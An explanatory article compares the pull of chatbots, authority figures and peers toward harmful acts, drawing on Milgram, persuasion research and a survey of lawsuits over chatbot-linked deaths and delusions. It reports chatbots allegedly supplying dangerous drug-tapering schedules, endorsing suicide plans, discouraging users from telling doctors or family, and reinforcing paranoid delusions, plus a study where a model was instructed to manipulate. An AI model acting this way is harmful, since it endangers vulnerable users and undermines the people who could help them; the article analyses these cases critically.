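# Human susceptibility to harmful influence from chatbots, authority and peers

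## Kinds of influence and how their strength is measured

*Mind What You Ask For* (2025), following the psychologist Herbert Kelman, defines social influence as a change in attitude or behaviour that one person or group causes in another. Much of it is useful: people quit smoking, wear seat belts and take their tablets partly because somebody urged them to. Some of it ends in injury or death, and psychologists have studied that kind since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly as orders from an authority or pressure from peers. Chatbots, a newer source of influence, are programs that converse in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. People now ask chatbots about medicines, marriages and debts, and some have come to harm afterwards. The influence of chatbots, authorities and peers is hard to compare because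 researchers have studied the three in different ways and reported the results in different units.

### Obedience, conformity, dares and advice

Obedience means doing what an authority figure orders, especially against one's own judgement. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* (Götz, Mitschke and Eder, 2023) treats inner conflict as essential to obedience. On this view, a person who obeys thinks the demand is wrong and carries it out anyway. For example, a doctor might tell a woman to stop taking a prescribed daily heart medicine that is dangerous to stop suddenly. If she trusts the doctor and sees no problem, she is taking expert advice. If she remembers a warning never to stop suddenly, objects, and then gives in when the doctor repeats the instruction, she is obeying.

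Obedience does not require a threat. In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram had an experimenter order volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. Milgram wrote in *Obedience to Authority* (1974) that he studied only obedience "willingly assumed in the absence of threat of any sort". Obedience depended on the standing of the person giving the orders. In one variation, a confederate posing as an ordinary participant gave the orders, and 4 of 20 people followed them to the end, compared with 26 of 40 when the experimenter gave them.

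Suppose instead that nobody tells the woman anything, but the friends she walks with give up the same medicine one by one, and she does too. Her friends may not know that they influenced her. This is conformity, which means changing one's answers or behavior to match a group without being ordered to. Macmillan's *Obedience to Authority*, a textbook chapter, contrasts this often subtle pressure with the direct and explicit pressure to obey.

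The same friends could tease her about her pillbox and dare her to go a week without it. A dare is a challenge from peers to take a risk, where refusing means losing standing with them. Research on adolescents often groups dares and conformity as "peer pressure", but they can differ in strength. In the experiment reported in *Driving Under the Influence of Risky Peers*, passengers inclined to take risks influenced young drivers even when they stayed passive, and influenced them more when they told the drivers what to do.

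In the last version, the woman tells a chatbot that the tablets make her tired and she is thinking of giving them up. The chatbot replies that many people feel better without them and that she knows her own body. This is advice, a recommendation that leaves the decision to the person who hears it. The chatbot has no rank over her, and she can ignore it without losing face. But advice can also include other kinds of influence. "Many people feel better" is an appeal to a group, and a reference to a medical guideline would carry some of the doctor's authority.

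### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion, in the broad sense used here, is any influence through communication that changes a belief or an action. This covers the doctor, the teasing friends and the chatbot, but not the friends who silently stopped taking their tablets.

Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) contrasts it with rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision. For example, a chatbot persuades a patient rationally if it explains the known side effects of her heart medicine, but manipulates her if it says her doctor does not care whether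 she lives.

El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that the two are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames the client's body. The distinction also does not determine whether anyone is harmed. Accurate information about side effects could lead the woman to a fatal decision if the chatbot does not know about her second illness.

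How often a source manipulates and how much it changes people need to be measured separately, because a more manipulative source is not necessarily more effective. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested this with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, who discussed public policy, investments or health supplements with a Google model. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, they gave it only a hidden goal to argue for and told it not to deceive. In the policy conversations, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies in the first condition and 8.8% in the second, but the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or actions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change.

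### Persuasive technology and open-ended conversation

The idea that computers can persuade is much older than chatbots. *Persuasive Computers* (Fogg, 1998) defined a persuasive computer as an interactive technology that attempts to change attitudes or behaviours. Fogg, a Stanford researcher, had in mind things like a heart-rate monitor that sounds an alarm when the wearer's pulse leaves a set range, or a CD-ROM character that praises children for eating vegetables. Fogg's book *Persuasive Technology* (2003) kept the definition but explicitly excluded coercion and deception. The idea spread well beyond health gadgets. MIT Technology Review (2010) reported that Fogg had taught many people who went on to work at Facebook and Google.

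Fogg defined persuasion as requiring intent, so a rainstorm that makes people buy umbrellas does not persuade them. In his view machines have no intentions of their own, so the intent has to come from whoever designs the technology, gives it to someone else or chooses to use it. An app that reminds the woman to take her tablets fits this definition, since somebody built it for that purpose. The chatbot that reassures her about stopping them fits badly, because probably nobody at the company wanted her to stop.

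A persuasive agent is a system that converses with a person and can change what the person believes or does, whether or not anyone built it to. The term is this broad because the effect on the person may be the same either way. Today's chatbots qualify without any special instruction. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) examined 7,657 replies that five language models gave in simulated everyday conversations, with no prompt to persuade. All but three replies contained at least one recognised persuasive technique, compared with 63.4% of human replies to similar questions on Reddit. The list of techniques was broad, and the most common was an appeal to logic. The results show that persuasion was routine in these conversations, but not that the advice was bad or that a real user would have followed it.

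Chatbots also differ from Fogg's examples in that they hold conversations. A heart-rate monitor has one message, and its designer chose the target behaviour in advance, whereas a chatbot's user can bring up anything and the replies adapt. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that this creates a new pattern of risk because the system can adjust its approach to the user's answers in real time, a long exchange can move someone in steps too small to notice, and there are far too many conversations for people to review.

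### Harm to oneself and harm to others

The woman with the heart medicine endangers herself. If she withheld her father's tablets on the same advice, she would endanger someone else. The distinction matters because most obedience experiments study harm to others, while most documented chatbot cases involve harm to the user.

Results about harming others do not transfer neatly to harming oneself. Milgram asked participants how strong a sample shock they would accept themselves. Of the 26 people who had obeyed to the end in one version of the experiment, only 7 would accept the 450-volt shock they had just administered, and 3 would not go above 45 volts. This suggests that people will follow orders to do things to a stranger that they would not accept for themselves. However, nobody ordered them to take the shock, so their answers measure preference rather than obedience.

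There are also reasons to expect the opposite. People who stop taking their medicine break no rule against hurting others, and many adults feel entitled to take risks with their own bodies that they would never impose on a parent. A person in despair may already want to harm themselves. Obedience experiments on harm to others therefore set neither an upper nor a lower limit on how many people would harm themselves if a chatbot urged them to.

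### Compliance rate and added effect

The compliance rate is the share of people who do what they are told or advised to do. If 40 of 100 patients stop their medicine after a chatbot encourages it, the compliance rate is 40%. But if 30 of the 100 would have stopped anyway, because of side effects, cost or forgetfulness, the encouragement accounts for only 10. The added effect is the share who act when urged minus the share who would have acted anyway. Here it is 40% minus 30%, or 10 percentage points.

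Milgram recognized that people might hurt someone simply because they had the chance, even without orders. To check, he ran a version in which participants could choose any shock level. One of 40 (2.5%) chose the highest level, compared with 65% under orders. Orders therefore added about 62 percentage points, nearly the whole compliance rate.

The compliance rate and the added effect can also differ widely. Götz and colleagues asked people to kill live beetles in an electric grinder, which was secretly modified so that no beetle was harmed. In the first experiment, 96% complied when the experimenter demanded it, against 32% when he stressed that the choice was theirs, an added effect of about 64 percentage points. In the second, the figures were 71% and 37%. The compliance rate was about a quarter lower than in the first experiment, but the added effect was roughly half as large, at 34 points.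 The experiments had only 45 and 61 participants, so the exact sizes are uncertain. All participants also ground coffee beans, whichever instructions they received, so for that task the compliance rate was 100% and the demand added nothing.

The measured strength of an influence depends heavily on what the comparison group experiences. In the beetle experiment, the experimenter still gave people the task and encouraged them to continue if they hesitated, so the 32% is not the share who would kill beetles unprompted. Akbulut and colleagues compared their chatbot with printed-style cards that also argued for one side, so their results show what conversation added to one-sided reading. On health, the cards were unusually persuasive, and the model with only a hidden goal strengthened beliefs less often than they did. Chatbot users who ask whether to stop a medicine have probably already thought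 about stopping, so the share who would stop anyway may be high.

A 65% obedience rate cannot be compared directly with a 10-point shift in opinion. The 65% counts everyone who carried out an act, including any who would have done it anyway. Persuasion studies often ask people to mark their view on a scale from 0 to 100 and report how far the average moved. Suppose patients rate the statement "I could safely stop this medicine", and after a chat the average rises from 30 to 40. Everyone may have moved 10 points, or one patient in five may have moved 50 and the rest not at all. In either case, the average does not measure how many stopped taking the medicine.

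Changes in belief do not always match changes in action. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, Indian participants were more likely than British and American participants to commit to an action on health and public policy, though fewer of them had strengthened their beliefs. Fogg recommended in 1998 that researchers measure behaviour, partly because it matters more in the real world and partly because they can observe it without relying on self-reports. That still seems right, although researchers studying dangerous acts usually have to measure a harmless substitute for ethical reasons.

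### Counting the extra harm

An added effect describes what happens when someone urges a dangerous act. It leaves out how often that happens. A simple formula puts the pieces together:

**Extra harmful acts = reach × harmful-push rate × (share acting when urged − share acting anyway)**

Reach is the number of people exposed to a source of influence, or the number of conversations in which they are exposed to it. A doctor may see a few thousand patients, a group of friends has a handful of members, and a popular chatbot has many millions of users. Reach and the other terms must use the same unit, so if reach counts conversations, the other terms must be per conversation.

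The harmful-push rate is the share of those encounters in which the source urges or endorses something dangerous. Obedience experiments can't measure it, because the experimenter gives the harmful order every time by design. For dares, *Peer pressure and risk-taking behaviors in children* (Lewis and Lewis, 1984) provides a rough figure. About half of the dares children reported put them or others at risk of injury or unhealthy habits. Poungpeth and colleagues found near-universal use of persuasive techniques by chatbots, but this doesn't measure the harmful-push rate, because encouraging a depressed student to see a counsellor also counts as persuasion.

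The term in brackets is the added effect, which can be negative if people resent the urging and do the opposite. The formula leaves out encounters in which a source talks someone out of a dangerous act. A full account would have to subtract the acts prevented in this way.

Small changes in any term can matter a great deal when reach is large, so a chatbot with a weak effect on each user could still cause more total harm than a very powerful authority with a small audience. But the terms need to describe the same people and the same act. An added effect measured on healthy volunteers choosing supplements may be a badly wrong estimate for a lonely user in a crisis. Fogg thought comparing computers with other media as persuaders was a dead end, because a finding that one program beats one video holds only for that program and that video. The same caution applies to comparing one chatbot with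 one experimenter in a laboratory coat.

The formula doesn't measure severity, so that has to be weighed separately. It counts a missed vitamin tablet and a missed heart tablet as one act each, but a source that causes a thousand missed vitamin tablets may do less damage than one that causes a single missed heart tablet.

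## Cases of people acting dangerously after talking to a chatbot

Since 2021, dozens of people have harmed themselves or someone else after talking to a chatbot about the act or the belief behind it. Most of the well-known cases involve OpenAI's ChatGPT, but others involve products from Character.AI, Google, Meta and Replika. The cases fall into three groups based on what the chatbot did, though several fit more than one. Some chatbots gave wrong or reckless advice, and the user followed it. Others supported something the user already intended to do. In the remaining cases, the user and the chatbot built up a delusion together, and the user acted on it.

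The quality of the evidence varies widely. A full transcript is the best record of what a chatbot wrote, but families and companies rarely publish one. More often the public knows the conversation from a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, which gives one side's account and quotes the messages that side's lawyers chose. A medical report can establish what happened to a patient's body, and a criminal court can establish what a defendant did, but neither necessarily establishes whether the chatbot caused it.

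### Wrong or reckless advice

The case with the firmest medical evidence concerns a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an American emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced the salt with sodium bromide bought online and ate it for three months. Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025) described the case in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* and reported a bromide level more than 200 times the top of the normal range. In hospital the man hallucinated and tried to escape, and staff placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. He recovered after three weeks of treatment.

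The blood test confirmed the poisoning, but ChatGPT's part is less certain because the doctors never saw the man's conversation. When they asked ChatGPT what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide. It also included a note that the context mattered, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride in some uses, such as cleaning, so the man may have received an answer that was correct for a use he didn't have in mind. He decided on his own to give up chloride, but apparently got the substitute from the chatbot. OpenAI responded to reporters by pointing to its terms of use, under which its services are not meant for treating any health condition.

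Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer from China who lived in Seattle, had severe epilepsy and took lamotrigine to prevent seizures. According to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, she was lonely, had lost her job, and averaged more than 1,500 messages a week with ChatGPT in 2025. She felt that the drug slowed her thinking and asked about lowering the dose. In her chat records, ChatGPT encouraged her to do so and gave her a schedule for going from 400 milligrams a day towards none over several weeks. It also reassured her about warning signs. Doctors told the newspaper that the reduction was unsafe and could trigger seizures.

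In early February 2026 Wan fell silent during a phone call with her father. She died that month of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, the term for when a person with epilepsy dies and doctors can find no other cause. Her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reported their argument that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence when it designed the schedule. They also allege that it advised her to hide the changes from her doctors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*. If true, this matters because her doctors were the people most likely to stop her. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) noted that no court has yet tested the claim that the reduction contributed to her death.

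Wan already wanted a lower dose, just as the man with the bromide already wanted less chloride. In both cases, the chatbot allegedly gave the person a way to act on that wish at home. The same pattern appears in the case of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old psychology student in California who died of an accidental overdose on 31 May 2025. Nelson had asked ChatGPT about recreational drugs for several years. On the night he died, he felt sick from one substance and asked whether a second would help. His parents allege that ChatGPT advised him to take it without warning him of the risk, according to ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son’s drug-induced death*. The lawyers' announcement, Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, adds that ChatGPT had encouraged increasingly dangerous behaviour for months. The local news site SFGate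 reviewed chat records and found replies that enthusiastically endorsed his drug use, so the evidence of encouragement does not come from the complaint alone.

Bad advice can also lead someone to do nothing. In a lawsuit reported in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed seeking care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (a blocked artery in the lungs).

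Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey, had begun to have episodes of confusion. A flirtatious Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie" repeatedly told him that it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York. His family tried to keep him at home, but he left and fell while hurrying to catch a train. He died three days later, on 28 March 2025. Reuters obtained the messages and published parts of them, so the chatbot's words are well established. Meta declined to comment on the death. The invitation was dangerous because of who received it, since the train journey would have been safe for most people.

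### Support for an existing intention

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, he began talking to ChatGPT in September 2024 about politics, books, family troubles and girls. In November he wrote that he felt numb and saw no meaning in life. ChatGPT at first replied sympathetically and encouraged him to think about what mattered to him. In January he asked about methods of suicide, and ChatGPT gave him specific information. By March he had attempted suicide.

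Adam's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025. Their lawyers allege in Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025) that ChatGPT validated, encouraged and assisted his suicide plans. The parents also allege that it systematically isolated him from the people close to him (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). According to the complaint, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan where his family would find it and stop him, and ChatGPT urged him not to. The family's lawyers counted 1,275 mentions of suicide in ChatGPT's messages, about six times as many as in Adam's. They intend to prove that OpenAI rushed the product to market for profit (Arshad, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, 2025).

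OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, and that he had misused the product. The company had acknowledged in August that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Both accounts could be true, because ChatGPT may have recommended help more than 100 times and still have supplied the information and discouraged the one signal that might have led his parents to intervene.

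Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming deeply attached to a chatbot that played Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He used it on Character.AI, a service on which users talk to fictional characters. The New York Times reported an exchange in which Setzer mentioned suicide and the character begged him not to hurt himself. But his mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that in another exchange it dismissed his doubts about going through with a suicide plan. In their last conversation, moments before his death, he spoke of coming home to it, and it answered that he should come "as soon as possible, my love".

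Those last words never mention death. Readers who know what followed will find it hard not to see a reference to it, but a lonely character in the role-play would also say them to an absent lover. Garcia's case therefore depends less on explicit encouragement than on the company's decision to offer a 14-year-old an intense relationship with a system that could not reliably recognise what he meant. Character.AI expressed its condolences and added safety measures in October 2024, and a year later it announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18.

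Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old man in Colorado, died by suicide in the autumn of 2025. His mother, Stephanie Gray, alleges in a complaint filed in January 2026 that ChatGPT described death to him as a peaceful end and rewrote *Goodnight Moon*, a picture book from his childhood, as a lullaby about his own death. Gordon had been using GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI withdrew and then brought back in August 2025. Gray considers the decision to bring it back part of the harm. The model had a reputation for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and affirm users whether or not they are right. OpenAI called the death tragic and said it was reviewing the complaint.

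It is hard to say when Gordon's intention began, since Gray argues that the conversations themselves made death attractive to him. The timing is clearer in the case of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old graduate of Texas A&M University who died in July 2025. In messages CNN reviewed, Shamblin told ChatGPT of his plan on the night he died, and it replied, "you're not rushing, you're just ready". ChatGPT was approving an intention he had already announced, but the messages don't show what he would have done if the replies had been different.

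Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide on 22 April 2026. His family denies that he intended to kill himself before he talked to ChatGPT, and their lawyers say he was healthy and had no history of mental illness. According to Tech Justice Law (2026), ChatGPT led him unprompted into philosophical conversations that convinced him that life was suffering and death was freedom. His father told KQED, for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that "eudaimonia", the ancient Greek idea of a flourishing life, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions.

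Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) gives more of the family's allegations. They say the conversations changed after Mathias mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher. In late March he allegedly asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself, and it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone. On the day he died, according to the family, it helped him schedule social media posts to appear after his death. The lawyers add that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. But teenagers often hide despair from their families, and finding no other cause does not show that the chatbot was the cause. Still, if the transcript supports the family, this would be one of the few cases in which the chatbot itself introduced the dangerous idea.

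#### Violence against other people

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, who was 19, broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a weapon and told a police officer that he had come to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a companion he called Sarai on Replika, an app that offers users an artificial friend or partner. When he wrote that he was an assassin, Sarai replied that it was impressed. When he wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it answered, "that's very wise". His case went through a criminal court, so prosecutors, defence lawyers and psychiatrists examined it.

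But Chail had older motives. In a video recorded before the break-in, he described the attack as revenge for the 1919 massacre of Indians by British troops at Amritsar. He had earlier sought jobs that might bring him close to the royal family. He pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act, and in October 2023 Mr Justice Hilliard sentenced him to nine years, to begin in a psychiatric hospital. The judge found that Chail had homicidal thoughts, and had acted on them, before he became psychotic. Replika's maker was not a party to the case, so the court had no reason to decide whether the company was at fault.

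The Florida State University shooting appears to be the reverse of Chail's case, in which Sarai gave encouragement but little practical help. In April 2025 a gunman killed two men, Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba, and wounded several other people on the campus in Tallahassee. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student there. According to NBC News and other outlets that reported on his chat logs, Ikner had asked ChatGPT practical questions about weapons and timing, and it answered some of them, including one shortly before the shooting began. The outlets reported little about any attempt by ChatGPT to talk him into an attack.

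Chabba's widow nevertheless alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The difference between encouragement and practical help matters when comparing chatbots with authority or peer pressure. A chatbot that answers a determined person's questions may make an attack easier or deadlier, and so contribute greatly to the harm, without changing what that person wants.

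In March 2026, a Welsh court sentenced 18-year-old Tristan Roberts to life in prison for murdering his mother. Roberts had asked DeepSeek's chatbot about weapons. It refused at first, then answered after he gave a false reason for asking. Someone who lies to get past a refusal has probably made up his mind already, so this looks like a failure of safeguards more than a case of influence.

### Delusions that user and chatbot built together

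In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former marketing executive, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. He had believed for months that she was spying on him and trying to poison him. Julie Jargon and Sam Kessler of The Wall Street Journal reconstructed his conversations with ChatGPT from videos he had posted online. When he claimed that his mother and a friend of hers had put drugs into his car's air vents, ChatGPT treated the accusation as credible and told him he was not crazy. It said that a Chinese restaurant receipt contained symbols linking his mother to a demon. It also suggested that he test her by watching her reaction when he disconnected a printer they shared.

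The last suggestion shows how such a delusion can grow. ChatGPT gave Soelberg a way to test his suspicion of his mother, and almost anything she did could then count as evidence. He also had a long record of mental illness and alcohol problems, so he may well have been paranoid before he used ChatGPT. The published chats contain no instruction to kill her. The Journal's reporters found that ChatGPT had at one point suggested that he contact emergency services, but this was about the poisoning he believed in. OpenAI expressed sorrow and said that it had contacted the local police. The executor of Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2025. Unlike most of the other people who died in these cases, Adams had never been part of the conversation.

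Eugene Torres, an accountant in New York, showed his ChatGPT transcript to Kashmir Hill, who described his case in The New York Times in June 2025. Torres had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal questions before he asked it about the idea that reality is a computer simulation. He was recovering from a painful break-up, and neither he nor his mother knew of any earlier illness that would explain a break with reality. ChatGPT told him that he was one of a few souls who had come to wake others from a false world. After he listed the medicines he took, it told him to stop his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety drugs, take more of another drug, and see as little of other people as possible, and he did all of this.

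He later asked ChatGPT whether he could fly if he jumped from his building and fully believed he could. ChatGPT replied that he would not fall, but he did not jump. The transcript is unusually strong evidence because ChatGPT explicitly told him to do dangerous things he had not asked permission to do, and he did several of them. OpenAI told the newspaper that it was working to reduce the ways ChatGPT might unintentionally reinforce harmful behaviour.

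When Torres grew suspicious and confronted ChatGPT, it said that it had lied to him and manipulated him, and that it had done the same to 12 other people. This confession is weak evidence because language models work by predicting text, so an accusation of manipulation can easily produce an admission, whether or not it is true. The same caution applies to what ChatGPT said about its conversations with Jacob Irwin, whose family alleges that it convinced him he could bend time. According to Good Morning America, Irwin spent 63 days in hospital between May and August 2025 and lost his job and his house. When his mother asked ChatGPT what had gone wrong, it listed six failures, including missing signs of distress and escalating the story when it should have paused. The list may well describe the transcript accurately, but a careful human reader could have written it too, and it doesn't show why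 ChatGPT responded as it did.

In July 2026 the family of a 29-year-old Alabama woman sued OpenAI over her suicide in June 2025. According to the news site AL.com, they allege that ChatGPT convinced her that she was a prophet and had to die to fulfil a divine prophecy. If that is accurate, the case is more extreme than Soelberg's, because the belief that the chatbot helped to build would itself have required her death. The complaint cannot establish how her belief began or whether she or ChatGPT first raised the prophecy, which is the deciding question in most of these cases.

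Similar cases have involved other chatbots. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old American, died by suicide in October 2025 after long conversations with Google's Gemini. His father alleges that Gemini convinced his son he was on a secret mission to free his conscious AI wife while federal agents hunted him, and that the conversations led him to attempt a mass attack near Miami's airport. In Belgium, a man who was extremely anxious about climate change died in 2023 after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot on the app Chai. Messages his widow gave to the newspaper La Libre show the chatbot encouraging his idea that he could sacrifice himself in exchange for AI saving the planet, and promising that they would live together in paradise.

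Delusions can also be about ordinary things. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit over a North Carolina woman who came to believe that her husband was abusive and would leave her with nothing if they divorced. The suit alleges that ChatGPT fuelled those beliefs and then wrote her a personal plan for murdering him. Such delusions are hard for chatbot companies to handle because many people who tell a chatbot that their husband is abusive are telling the truth.

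### The lawsuits as of December 2026

The first major case, Garcia's suit over Sewell Setzer's death, never reached a jury. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, covers what its chatbots write. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. The court never decided the question, because in January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle the case along with others from Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms. A settlement does not establish that the company was at fault, and it ends the case before a court can hear the full evidence.

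Most of the private suits against OpenAI are now grouped in a San Francisco court. Seven were filed at once in November 2025, four over suicides and three by people who had survived delusions or breakdowns. On 30 January 2026 a judge ordered that 13 suits be coordinated, over the objection of one plaintiffs' lawyer, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), includes the suits brought by Irwin and by Shamblin's family. Coordination means that one judge handles the steps before trial, such as the exchange of evidence, for cases that raise the same questions. The claims stay separate, so each plaintiff still has to prove what happened in their own case.

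Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* explains that the coordinated cases arose from GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew that model in February 2026, according to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*. Mathias Habib's last conversations came later, so his family's case may test whether the problem ended when OpenAI retired one unusually agreeable model.

Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the proceeding. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that on 4 August he approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, with four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee. By 1 December the proceeding had grown to 33 suits, according to Focal News.

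Much depends on whether ChatGPT is legally a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a plaintiff has to show that a defect in a product caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, to which this standard would not apply. The families argue that design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, are defects. Earlier rulings about social media differ. National Law Review cites a 2023 California ruling that Facebook is more like a service, and a federal ruling from the same year that declined to classify whole platforms and examined their individual functions. The federal approach would suit the families better, because a court could treat a feature that keeps a distressed teenager talking as a product without classifying ChatGPT as a whole. In the Setzer case, Judge Conway had treated Character.AI's app as a product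 for claims about its design.

The suit over the Florida State University shooting is a separate case in a Florida federal court, where the parties have so far argued about whether it can go ahead. Chabba's widow has told the court that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In April 2026, Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's role in the shooting, and the state sued OpenAI in June.

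The number of government suits rose sharply in October. On the 14th, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, compared the complaints and found long identical passages, because the states had coordinated and shared lawyers. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims, particularly to parents, that its products were safe. Their examples include dangerous medical advice, support for delusions, and failure to discourage suicide and violence. They also present the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI tried to manipulate users and make them dependent. A further accusation concerns the collection of children's data, as does a proposed class action that a mother filed in federal court on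 13 October.

Four more private suits were filed in San Francisco on the same day as the states' complaints. One is the Habib family's. Two others are from Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them psychotic. Both are now recovering. According to their lawyers at Tech Justice Law, Hill had longed to communicate with someone who had died, and Works had wanted a reliable source of information. Wan's parents sued two weeks later.

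The state suits could succeed even if the families' suits fail. A state that accuses a company of misleading the public has to show that the company's statements about safety were deceptive, but it doesn't have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, as the families do. As of early December 2026, the families' suits against OpenAI are still open, and the courts have not yet decided whether ChatGPT was responsible for any of the deaths.

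## How far the cases show that a chatbot caused the act

How alarming a chatbot's messages are does not establish whether they changed what the user did. Saying that a chatbot "caused" an act can also mean several things, and each needs different evidence.

### What "caused" could mean

In the strictest sense, a chatbot caused an act if the act would not have happened without it. In a weaker sense, it caused the act if the person would have acted anyway, but later or in a less harmful way. For example, someone determined to cut down an epilepsy drug might have done it more slowly without a chatbot's schedule. The chatbot did not cause the act if it was only present, like a diary in which a person records a decision already made.

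A chatbot that makes a person act sooner can thereby cause the act. Suicidal crises often pass, so a person who would otherwise have waited a week might never have acted.

California courts are hearing most of the suits against OpenAI. They ask whether the defendant was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. A substantial factor need not be the only cause, so a user's earlier illness does not by itself defeat a claim. But conduct usually doesn't qualify if the same harm would have happened without it.

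A chatbot's role can differ between two acts by the same person. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, and separate suits deal with the two deaths. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the suit over Soelberg's suicide because the judge doubted that the state case about the mother's death would settle every issue (Daily Journal, 2026). Conversations that fed Soelberg's suspicion of his mother could have contributed to her death without being the reason he killed himself.

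### Evidence from the conversation

If the chatbot is the first to mention a dangerous idea and the person then acts on it, the chatbot probably contributed to the act, which is why Eugene Torres's transcript is such strong evidence. The evidence is weaker when the user raises the idea and the chatbot agrees.

Word counts are poor evidence of who introduced an idea. By the family's count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide about six times as often as Adam Raine did. A careful chatbot could produce a similar ratio, because chatbots tend to write much more than their users and a reply that urges someone to call a suicide helpline also mentions suicide.

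A change of plan is better evidence, particularly of the weaker kind of causation. If someone had decided on one plan and switched to a more dangerous one right after the chatbot suggested it, the chatbot probably made the outcome worse, even if the person would have done something harmful anyway. To show this, a lawyer or doctor needs a record of the earlier plan, which often exists only in the same conversation.

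Discouraging someone from seeking help can matter as much as encouraging the act. The parents of Bowen Wan and Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT discouraged their children from seeking help. OpenAI has used Raine's messages to argue the opposite. Its court filing, reported by Claims Journal (2025), said he had told ChatGPT that he repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and that they ignored him. If that is accurate, some chances of rescue had already failed, but another request for help might still have worked.

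Timing is hard to interpret, whether the act is sudden or follows a slow deterioration. People often open such a conversation because they are already in crisis, so when someone acts minutes after an encouraging reply, the crisis may explain both the conversation and the act. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, rarely with a single tipping point. Some first lose sleep, withdraw from other people and use the chatbot compulsively. Heavy use could therefore be a cause of the illness, an early symptom of it, or both.

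### Deaths to expect without any chatbot effect

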